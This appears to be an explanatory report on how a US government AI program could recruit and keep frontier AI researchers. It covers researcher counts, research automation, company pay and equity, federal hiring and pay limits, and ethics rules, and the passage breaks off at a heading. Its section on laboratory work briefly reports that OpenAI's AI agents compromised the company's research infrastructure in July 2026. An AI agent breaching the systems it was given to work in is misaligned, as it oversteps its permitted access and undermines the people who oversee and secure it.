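# Government recruitment and retention of frontier AI researchers

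## Who frontier AI researchers are and what a state program would need them for

Frontier AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who can design, train, test or secure the most capable AI models of their day. Most work for a few private companies, called frontier laboratories, and very few work for governments. A government that wanted a state AI program, which it would lead itself to build or control frontier AI, would have to recruit and retain some of these researchers, directly or indirectly. The problem is most pressing for the United States, because the best-funded laboratories are American.

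Supporters of a state program usually cite military advantage or the danger of leaving such a powerful technology to companies. The number of researchers the state would need depends less on its motive than on how much of the work it wants to do itself.

### The work inside a frontier laboratory

Building a model starts with pretraining. Engineers feed a neural network an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the network learns by predicting what comes next. A large run uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) noted that training a single model could cost more than $100 million in total. Pretraining researchers choose the data and the size of the network, and they have to guess which improvements seen in small trial models will also work in a large one.

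Post-training turns the raw network into a model people can use. Researchers train it further on worked examples and human ratings. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. Much of the labor goes into building environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring.

Infrastructure engineers write the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one job and the software for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Evaluation staff measure what a model can do, including dangerous abilities. Security staff protect a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They now also have to contain the laboratory's own AI agents, models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves.

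Evaluation and security findings can halt a lab's other work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes two examples from the summer of 2026 in *Research acceleration*, a September account of how its own research was changing. On July 20 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it shut down the service that training ran on and later restored it under heavy restrictions. On August 7 it confined work on its new Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

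The same account helps explain why general AI skill is a poor substitute for recent experience. OpenAI described research as a chain of steps: someone designs an improvement, writes tests for it, builds the infrastructure to try it at scale, catches bugs and unsafe behavior, and merges what works into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process, so a team with ten excellent pretraining scientists and nobody who can keep the chips running would make little progress.

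Much of the knowledge is also secret, and it goes out of date quickly. When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, examined the AI company Anthropic in the fall of 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also estimated that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. If that is roughly right, a researcher who left a laboratory in late 2025 has already missed a great deal, and a professor who never worked in one may not know the current methods.

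### How many there are and where they work

Nobody has a good count of frontier AI researchers. The narrowest estimate comes from Naveen Rao, who has founded several AI companies. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future* quotes him as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. His estimate is an informed impression with no survey behind it, and it covers only the people who could lead the core of the work.

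At the other extreme, some measures cover the whole AI workforce. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, covers people who "design, train, fine-tune, scale, and deploy AI systems". CSET trained a classifier to identify such jobs and ran it on US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. This is a sensible way to measure demand across an economy, but it cannot distinguish someone who has led a frontier training run from someone who adapts a finished model for a bank. Stanford HAI's similarly broad *AI Index Report 2026* found that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. A falling inflow makes hiring harder, but it does not show how many people can build a frontier model.

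The group that matters to a state program lies somewhere between these. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists the best-resourced frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta. Their research organizations together probably employ a few thousand people. That is a guess based on the size of the companies, and it overstates the number of researchers, because OpenAI, for one, calls everyone in its research organization a researcher, including people who manage projects. Chinese laboratories employ others, most of whom an American program could not recruit.

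Roughly, then, a couple of hundred people could lead the hardest parts, and a few thousand have done some part recently. There is indirect evidence that the core is small, because senior researchers keep leaving to start new laboratories with very few colleagues of similar standing. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, looked at who had joined several of these laboratories. At the one led by David Silver, formerly head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, it found three clear cases of senior researchers from established laboratories, including Silver, and one probable case. It found a very narrow base at another, AMI Labs. Founders and investors evidently think a handful of such people is enough to begin with, but it is unclear whether it is enough to catch up.

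### Three forms a state program could take

The state could build its own laboratory, pay companies to do the work under contract, or take over a company that already does it. No agency seems to have published a headcount for any of these, so the numbers below are rough calculations from the estimates above.

A state laboratory would need the most new people. If Rao's estimate of a couple of hundred is right and the five big developers share them evenly, which is surely wrong in detail, each has about forty. A state laboratory that wanted to match one of them would have to hire forty people of that rank, about one in five of all those in existence, from employers with every reason to keep them. It would also need a wider staff of between several hundred and a thousand, if the few thousand people below that rank are also divided by five, though not all of these would need frontier experience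 on arrival. Hiring would also be slow to take effect. FutureSearch expects garden leave, the period in which a departing employee may not start work for a competitor, to delay many moves between laboratories by six to twelve months.

If a government contracts the work out, the researchers stay where they are and the government hires people to decide what to buy, check what it gets and keep it secure. If it wanted five to ten people who understood each of the five kinds of work, it would need roughly 25 to 50. Hiring them may be easier than staffing a state laboratory, but the work is hard to do from outside. METR's review of Anthropic dealt with only one question, and it ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had internal data, about 15 interviews with key staff and a great deal of time from two of Anthropic's best-informed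 researchers on the subject, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even so, METR's understanding of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. A government overseeing three or four contractors would face many such questions at once, some of them urgent.

The US government has few such staff today. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on who could respond to a national security crisis involving AI, found some capable federal teams, but they are often small and overextended. Most of the relevant expertise is in industry, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers.

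In a takeover, the state would acquire several hundred to a thousand research staff along with the company's chips, code and models, so it would have to recruit almost nobody on the first day. But the staff could resign, and competitors would readily hire them. The state would need to persuade the whole research staff to stay, above all the forty or so at the core, who would be hardest to replace. It would also need the same few dozen overseers as it would under contracts, because someone in government has to understand what the company is doing.

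### What the US government has now

None of these programs exists in the United States. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Donald Trump announced on October 4, 2026, comes closest in name. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It coordinates federal agencies and builds no models. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force will not function as an AI research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

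Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the force, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring rules. He was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint, so he knows what technology companies offer people. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects of the report as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. Staffing is not among them. The force may take it up anyway, but nothing public commits it to do so.

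The Pentagon now also has a Super Intelligence Office, the new name for its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programs are unchanged. Those programs put AI to military use, and companies do much of the work. In July 2026, for example, the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order to integrate its data platform. The government's main in-house group for testing frontier models is CAISI, a small center in the Commerce Department.

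### Whether automation will shrink the number

All of these headcounts are based on the assumption that people do the research, which is becoming less true. The best evidence is in two reports from November 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete without human help the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so improvements in the models may account for only part of the gain.

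The average hides large differences between kinds of work. The figures below are from OpenAI's report, as reported by TechRadar (*OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*), Infobae (*OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026) and the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

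| Kind of work | Tasks agents finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The case for needing fewer people rests partly on surveys of researchers. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer, iXBT reports, was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without them, so a state laboratory that needed 500 staff without agents would need 300 with them. The question was hypothetical, and respondents did not have to live with their choices. Still, the result is consistent with another poll in the same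 report, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

In an assessment published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up, roughly 80% according to Infobae, to the use of AI in research. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people and less from AI working alone. In informal polls, some employees had guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

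Work that agents cannot speed up may limit how much they raise a researcher's output. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half on everything else, and each finished piece of work needs both in fixed proportion. If agents made the coding instantaneous, the researcher would finish only twice as much. More generally, if a share *s* of the time goes to work that agents cannot speed up, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/*s*. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used a model of this kind to argue that large gains in coding speed may mean much smaller gains in output, though others at METR disagree. The assumption of fixed proportions is weak because researchers can change how they work, for instance by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about a few.

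If the bottleneck is real, people who can do the part of research that isn't automated become more valuable, and at present that part appears to be judgment. In OpenAI's September account, people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what agents produced. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI released in November, the post-training and safety researchers credited every main idea they named to a person. Pretraining researchers, however, described working out some ideas together with the company's agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly summarized METR's finding as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training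 on its own. It is unclear how long that will last, and one OpenAI researcher interviewed for the November report had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

AI agents would let a state program build a model as good as today's best with fewer people. That advantage could disappear if the government wanted to keep pace with the companies, which are using the same agents to go faster. OpenAI, for example, has kept recruiting, at least for safety work.

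Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work with their companies' newest models, some of them unreleased. A state laboratory starting from nothing would have to rent its agents from the companies it was trying to match, and it might get older ones. If the government took over a company, it would get the agents along with the staff. If it contracted with companies instead, it would rely heavily on its own evaluators. Building evaluation environments is among the tasks that OpenAI's agents most often failed to finish, so the jobs of the few dozen overseers may be among the last to be automated.

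## The pay gap between AI companies and government

Frontier AI researchers earn several times the US government's normal maximum pay. They receive a salary, equity (company shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price), and sometimes a bonus. Equity is usually the largest part. It is also the hardest to compare with a government salary, because its value depends on how well the company does.

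### Salary, bonus and equity

Salaries are fairly easy to check because companies advertise them. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes*, an advertisement for people to build training environments, lists $500,000 to $850,000 a year. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* lists $320,000 to $850,000. The maximums OpenAI advertises are lower. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, for the team that automates the company's own research, lists $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. OpenAI advertises another research post at $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity and, for eligible staff, a performance bonus.

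Actual salaries seem close to these. US employers have to report base pay when they hire foreign specialists, and Inc. Russia lists researcher salaries of $245,000 to $685,000, based on a year of OpenAI's reports. A typical salary is therefore probably around $500,000, about twice the $253,100 top rate on the pay scale for senior federal officials.

Equity is worth more than salary. OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a workforce of roughly 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. Its British subsidiary, which has to publish accounts, spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff that year, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Wages made up £87.4 million of this and share awards £167.8 million, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális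 összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), or about $1.06 million in wages and $2 million in shares per person. The total was roughly double the year before, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Some of the 110 work in sales or marketing, so the average researcher among them probably got more, but in such a small group a few very large awards could account for much of the total.

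Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff between July and September 2026, or $322,000 each for the quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. About $1.1 billion of that was equity. At that rate, the average employee costs the company about $460,000 a year in cash, including benefits and payroll taxes, and $830,000 in equity.

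The equity figure is too low because it leaves out most of what Anthropic has promised. Most of the missing amount is restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares once the holder has worked long enough and the company has registered its shares for sale to the public. Anthropic did not have to count them as an expense until it listed on the stock market. At the end of June it still had $23.7 billion of RSU expense to record over an average of about 2.1 years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Spread evenly over those years and 5,300 employees, this adds roughly $2 million per person per year, which brings the average total to about $3 million, close to the figure for OpenAI's London staff.

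These averages cover everyone from administrators to chief scientists, and a few very large awards raise them. The calculations below use $1.5 million a year for a typical researcher, made up of $500,000 in salary and $1 million in shares. This is a cautious figure, and many researchers probably earn more.

### After Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered some researchers at rival companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta. OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, and later dropped its rule that new employees had to wait six months for their first shares, as Hindustan Times reported.

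Since then, rising share prices have probably enriched more researchers than Meta did. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic granted its chief executive options at $2.38 a share in June 2025, and that a share was worth $17.66 by the end of that year. Employees could sell some shares at $25.91 in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The company went public on November 19 at $83 a share, and its shares closed that day at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

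Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated just before Anthropic's listing that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The figure is modeled because Anthropic does not disclose individual holdings. If it is about right, one in nine Anthropic employees now holds a sum similar to the Meta offers that made news.

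Most of the employees who became rich did not need to be stars. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that a very junior employee who joined early should do better than a very senior one who joined just before the listing. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that, by a New York Times calculation, options on $1 million of stock awarded in 2024 are now worth about $66 million on average once fully vested. A researcher's wealth is therefore a poor guide to how much a state program would need them, though it affects what they would lose by leaving.

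### Why leaving early is expensive

Company equity vests gradually, meaning that employees come to own it over time. Under a common schedule, which Anthropic used for its chief financial officer in 2024, a quarter of the award vests after one year and the rest vests monthly over the next three years. Someone who leaves keeps the vested equity and loses the unvested equity.

Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic at the end of 2025 and received $4 million of shares at $17.66 each, or about 226,500 shares. If she leaves for a government job after one year, when a quarter of them have vested, she loses about 169,900 shares, worth $14.1 million at the $83 offer price. Her salary also falls from $500,000 to $253,100, so she loses about $740,000 in pay over the remaining three years of vesting, one-nineteenth of the value of the lost shares.

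IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported that Benson said Anthropic had lost very few staff and that employees understood what they could give up by leaving. He runs a business that trades in shares like Anthropic's, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

A researcher at Anthropic who wanted to sell all their vested shares before joining the government could not do it at once. Staff could sell 10% on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the next results. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must set them 60 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

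### Four years in a company and in government

New recruits cannot expect gains like those of the past two years. Anthropic's shares rose about 35-fold between June 2025 and the listing, and another rise of that size would value the company at around $50 trillion. The table below therefore assumes a flat share price. It also assumes no raises or bonuses, and ignores taxes and benefits. The researcher starts now on a salary of $500,000, with $4 million in shares that vest over four years. The table compares this with federal salaries of $253,100 and $400,000. The higher figure is the president's salary and is far above the limit for nearly all civil servants.

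| Four years of work | Salary | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | $2.00 million | $4.00 million | $6.00 million |
| Government at $253,100 | $1.01 million | none | $1.01 million |
| Government at $400,000 | $1.60 million | none | $1.60 million |

The gap is about $5 million at the lower federal rate and $4.4 million at the higher one. A raise to $400,000 would be large and controversial by federal standards but would close only about 12% of the gap. The company package would be worth $10 million if the shares doubled in value and $2 million if they became worthless, which is still more than either government job pays.

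### What 500 researchers would cost

A state laboratory with 500 research staff would fall within the range estimated earlier for matching one of the big developers. At $1.5 million each a year, they would cost $750 million. But about 40 of them would have to be top researchers. If each of those got $100 million over four years, which is modest compared with Meta's offers, the 40 would cost $1 billion a year and the other 460 would cost $690 million, for a total of about $1.7 billion. At federal rates, the same 500 people would cost $127 million or $200 million a year, depending on the rate.

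Replacing the shares they left behind would cost more. At the end of September, Anthropic's staff had about $46 billion of paper gains on unvested options, by subtraction from The Standard's figures. They also had 1.03 billion unvested RSUs, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*, worth about $85 billion at the offer price. Together these average about $25 million per employee. For 500 people, that is roughly $12 billion, or $3 billion a year over four years. Most of this would replace the $1.7 billion rather than add to it, because unvested shares are pay for work not yet done.

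Computing costs far more than a market-rate payroll. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Training, research and internal use therefore cost about $12 billion a year, and the market-rate payroll would add roughly 14% to that. The gap will soon widen, since the company's five largest computing contracts will cost an estimated $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. All its contracts for computing and other infrastructure could total up to $807 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Staff would also need AI agents. At list prices, Anthropic's internal use of its own model has exceeded its non-stock personnel costs since April, according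 to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

Any government that could afford a frontier laboratory could afford $1.7 billion a year for its researchers. Paying them federal rates instead would save about $1.5 billion a year but might leave $12 billion of computing in the hands of a weaker team. So for a state laboratory, the main obstacle to matching company pay is legal and political. Congress would have to let an agency pay a typical researcher nearly four times as much as the president, and the best researchers many times more, while their colleagues in government stayed on the normal pay scale.

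AI companies have a milder version of this problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers partly because it would have been unfair to equally skilled colleagues, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. For a government program that needed only 25 to 50 overseers, paying market rates would cost just $38 million to $75 million a year, but the same pay limits would apply.

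Money would be a serious obstacle to retaining staff if the state took over a company and its shares lost their value. Compensating Anthropic's staff for their unvested equity would cost about $130 billion at the November offer price.

### How much pay researchers would give up

Nobody seems to have measured how large a pay cut a frontier researcher would accept for a government job. The nearest evidence from recruiters comes from RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. It interviewed private-sector recruiting experts, who agreed emphatically that the federal pay scale is not sufficient. One said their company paid software engineers more than the law allows for anyone in GS-15, the top grade of the main civil-service scale, or in the Senior Executive Service above it, according to ARI's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*. Recruiters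 may overestimate how much pay matters, because it is one of their main tools and they mostly deal with people who want to work for companies.

The pay gap may be much smaller for ordinary technical jobs. *Demographic Diversity of the Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Workforce* (Coe, Lytell and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier RAND report which suggested that the average difference between public and private pay in these fields is not that large. But that average covers a very broad workforce and predates the recent rise in AI pay, so it is a poor guide to the gap for people who have trained frontier models.

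Some researchers have turned down money. Amodei said that several of his employees refused Meta's offers and that some would not even talk to Zuckerberg. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 64% at Meta. Many of them believed in the company's focus on safety, but they also held shares that later rose enormously in value, so it is hard to tell how much they thought they were sacrificing. Staying in a very well-paid job is also much easier than moving to a government job that pays $253,100.

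Anthropic also encourages staff to give shares to charity. People it hired before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three for each one. Later hires can pledge a quarter, and the company matches them one for one, according to Mint. It is unclear how many have pledged. This does not necessarily help government recruiters, because a researcher who plans to donate the money may decide that the shares would do more good than a government job.

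The government's best prospects may be people who already have enough money to accept lower pay. Employees who joined Anthropic in 2024 will have vested their first equity awards by the end of 2028, and many could then live on a federal salary without lowering their standard of living. However, Anthropic will probably offer new awards to those it most wants to keep.

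## Federal hiring authorities, pay limits and ethics rules

A US agency needs legal authority to hire a researcher and, usually, separate authority to pay more than the standard scale allows. The researcher must also comply with ethics rules that stop officials from profiting from their own decisions. Agencies already have fairly quick ways to appoint AI specialists. Paying them well is harder, and the ethics rules can be an even bigger obstacle for anyone who holds shares in an AI company.

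### From job notice to first day

Most federal civilian posts are in the competitive service, where applicants compete under rules set by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Under OPM's standard model, a hire takes 80 days. The agency takes about 8 days to define the post and decide how to assess applicants, then about 12 to post the notice on USAJOBS, the federal job site, and collect applications. Human resources staff then have 16 days to screen and rank the applicants, and the hiring manager has 15 days to interview and choose. Making the offer and starting the background check take another 15 days, and the new employee starts work two weeks later.

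Federal hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, which sets a target of 80. Critical technical posts often take six to nine months to fill, according to the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* estimates that, for jobs involving classified information, the security clearance alone typically takes two to six months or more.

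Federal hiring is slow, and its screening can also pick the wrong people. According to the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, in early 2025 human resources staff with no background in the subject judged the applications for 90% of open posts. Applicants rated their own skills in a questionnaire, and nobody checked the ratings. Staff then compared each résumé with the wording of the job description and passed the top three to the hiring manager, who had to start again if none of them was suitable. Only 51% of the jobs on USAJOBS led to a hire. Under this system, a scientist who had led a large training run could easily lose to someone who had copied phrases from the advertisement.

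Staff also had to apply veterans' preference, which gives many people who have served in the armed forces a legal advantage in hiring. Eligible veterans get five or ten extra points when examiners score applicants out of 100, and go ahead of the others in their group when examiners sort applicants by quality. The rule is more likely to hinder than help an agency that wants to hire a frontier researcher, because probably few such researchers are veterans.

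The Trump administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 put more weight on skills and aimed to cut hiring times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*. OPM wants agencies to test competence for every post by fiscal year 2027, up from about 20% of posts in 2024. There is some evidence that this can speed up hiring. When the Interior Department had specialists assess applicants, the average time to make a selection fell from 45 days to 16. For frontier AI, however, the government has few specialists who could assess applicants.

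### Faster routes and their pay limits

Direct hire is the simplest way around the ranking process. An agency must still advertise the job, but it can then appoint any qualified applicant without rating, ranking or veterans' preference. OPM grants this authority for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. According to its *Direct Hire Authority*, OPM approved direct hire for AI posts across the government in December 2023, and the approval lasts until the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. It covers grades GS-9 to GS-15 and does not raise their pay.

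Schedule A lets agencies hire outside the competitive service for categories of work that OPM approves, and recruit a particular person they already have in mind. Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government for one or two years, uses this route. The Institute for Law & AI thought that Tech Force's tests and interviews might add only a few weeks, but other steps take longer. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, also published by the institute, found that hiring under even expedited authorities routinely takes three to six months.

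The Pentagon has more generous powers and can appoint up to 2,500 "highly qualified experts" from outside government without the usual appointment rules. Their terms normally last up to five years, with one possible extra year for national security reasons, according to PolicyRisk's guide to the law, *Attracting Highly Qualified Experts*. An expert can receive up to 50% on top of basic pay, but the total cannot exceed the vice president's salary, according to PolicyRisk. That salary is roughly $290,000 in 2026.

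DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has a similar power, as do military laboratories and some other defense offices. Appointments last up to four years and can be extended for two more. DARPA can also pay the moving costs of up to 15 new hires a year, according to PolicyRisk. Most of these experts come under the same total pay limit, but the U.S. Code allows basic pay in certain designated posts to reach 150% of the vice president's pay, or about $435,000.

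The Department of Homeland Security launched its own pay system for cybersecurity specialists in November 2021, which bases pay on a person's skills instead of a civil-service grade. The system could help a state AI program hire people who protect model weights, but it was not designed for people who train models.

| Route | Who qualifies | Maximum pay | Length | Number of posts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
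| Competitive hiring | Applicants who rank highest | $195,200 on the main scale (2025) | Usually permanent | No general cap | 101 days on average; often six to nine months for technical posts |
| Direct hire for AI | Any qualified applicant, GS-9 to GS-15 | Same as above | Permanent or temporary | No general cap | No ranking, but the agency must advertise |
| Schedule A | People for work that OPM has approved | Usually the same as above | Varies; one to two years in Tech Force | No general cap | Often three to six months |
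| Highly qualified experts | Outside experts hired by the Pentagon | About $290,000 in total | Five years, plus one | 2,500 | No ordinary competition |
| DARPA's special authority | Eminent scientists, engineers and some other specialists | About $290,000 in total; more in certain posts | Four years, plus two | Limited by law | No ordinary competition |
| Homeland Security cyber pay | Cybersecurity specialists | Normally the vice president's salary | Permanent or renewable | Set by the department | The department's own skills tests |

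Some civilian agencies have their own special hiring powers. The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* lets the Energy Department's under secretary for science appoint up to 60 scientists, engineers and other professionals without regard to civil-service laws.

Agencies can add bonuses to ordinary salaries. The usual limit on annual staff bonuses is 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, America First Policy Institute, March 2026). But salary, awards and bonuses together could not exceed $250,600 in 2025, so the best-paid staff gain least from bonuses.

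A government laboratory inside the Pentagon could appoint 500 researchers under the existing expert authority, if other offices had not already filled the positions. It could not pay them competitively, because the $290,000 limit is below the $320,000 minimum salary Anthropic advertised for its Frontier Red Team, and Anthropic also offers shares.

### Critical position pay

A 1990 law allows agencies to offer critical position pay, which exceeds the normal federal limits, for posts that require an extremely high level of expertise and are critical to an important mission. An agency can use the extra pay only to the extent needed to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. No more than 800 posts across the government can have it at once, and no more than 30 of those can be on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the most senior officials.

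Agencies have hardly used critical position pay authority. In 2025 OPM had approved it for 65 posts in 15 agencies, but only nine agencies used it, for 25 people in all, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). OPM blames its own earlier rules, which set a lower standard pay limit and required agencies to show "exceptional circumstances" to pay up to the top Executive Schedule rate. Paying more required "rare circumstances" and the president's written approval. The rules did not define either phrase.

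OPM replaced the rules for critical position pay on August 26, 2026. The default limit is now the top Executive Schedule rate, $253,100, and the director of OPM can approve more in writing after consulting the White House budget office. An agency that wants more must supply pay data for comparable jobs, evidence that it has difficulty recruiting and proof that the candidate is exceptional. The OPM director's memorandum to agencies, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), lists "advanced research leaders" among the suitable posts.

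Neither the rule nor the memorandum states a maximum for these higher rates, so Kupor could in theory approve $500,000 for a researcher at CAISI. That would match a typical company salary but would not replace the company shares.

The best-known use of critical position pay authority in 2026 was for national security investment programs, which have little to do with AI. On May 29 President Trump approved pay of up to $400,000 for up to 400 posts supporting these programs. The White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce* describes the intended recipients as "investment, engineering, financial, and legal professionals" who would expand the supply of critical minerals, advanced materials and other strategic goods. In *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), Kupor wrote that the government had lacked people with dealmaking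 experience in industries such as semiconductors and shipyards. An engineer who assesses a chip factory for one of these programs could qualify, but a researcher who trains or tests AI models would need a separate approval.

The 400 investment posts count toward the cap of 800. If OPM fills them all and keeps the 65 it had already approved, 335 will be left for every other purpose. That is more than enough for the 25 to 50 overseers a contract-based program might need, who would cost up to $20 million a year at $400,000 each. It is too few for a laboratory of 500, so either Congress would have to raise the cap or the laboratory would have to reserve critical pay for its core researchers and accept a large pay gap among colleagues.

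Critical pay is also less secure than an ordinary salary. Approvals come up for review each year, and an agency can reduce or end the extra pay. Employees cannot appeal if the agency warned them that this might happen. They keep what they have already received, but a researcher who left a company for the job would not get her unvested shares back.

### Conflicts of interest and company shares

The main conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, broadly makes it a crime for federal employees to take part personally and substantially in an official decision or other specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. Those interests include shares, even unvested ones. The law also covers the financial interests of an employee's spouse, of any outside employer, and of a company with which the employee is negotiating or has arranged a future job.

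Suppose a researcher joins CAISI while she owns $4 million of Anthropic shares. She could not help test an Anthropic model if the result might affect the share price. She might also have to avoid work on OpenAI's models, because a finding that harms one company can help its closest competitor. The shares would restrict her much less in an unrelated software job at the Department of Agriculture. The law therefore most restricts the people a government AI program needs most, because they would be overseeing, buying from or competing with companies whose shares they own.

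She usually has three options. She can recuse herself, which means staying out of the matter. Her agency can grant a waiver if it concludes that her stake is too small to be likely to affect her judgment, a conclusion that would be hard to justify for a $4 million stake. Or she can sell the shares, which is called divestiture. Even if she sells, under Office of Government Ethics (OGE) guidance she has a "covered relationship" with her former employer for a year, so she would normally need permission to work on matters in which the company was directly involved.

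Officials who have to sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can defer the capital gains tax under section 1043 of the tax code. They must get a certificate of divestiture from OGE before selling, then put the proceeds into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days. They owe the tax when they sell those new investments. On a gain of $10 million, at the top 20% federal rate, this defers $2 million in tax. Special government employees, who may serve at most 130 days a year, are not eligible.

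The relief helps employees who want to diversify anyway. It does not help with unvested shares, which they cannot sell, or make up for growth they miss after selling. It is also of limited use to Anthropic's staff for now, because the company lets them sell vested shares only in stages. Salvador and colleagues name the need to divest as one reason AI experts hesitate to join the government. The problem is worse for short appointments. *Building AI Surge Capacity* points out that few people will want to sell everything for a brief stint, and that restrictions on later work can long outlast the government job.

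### Taking leave and keeping the shares

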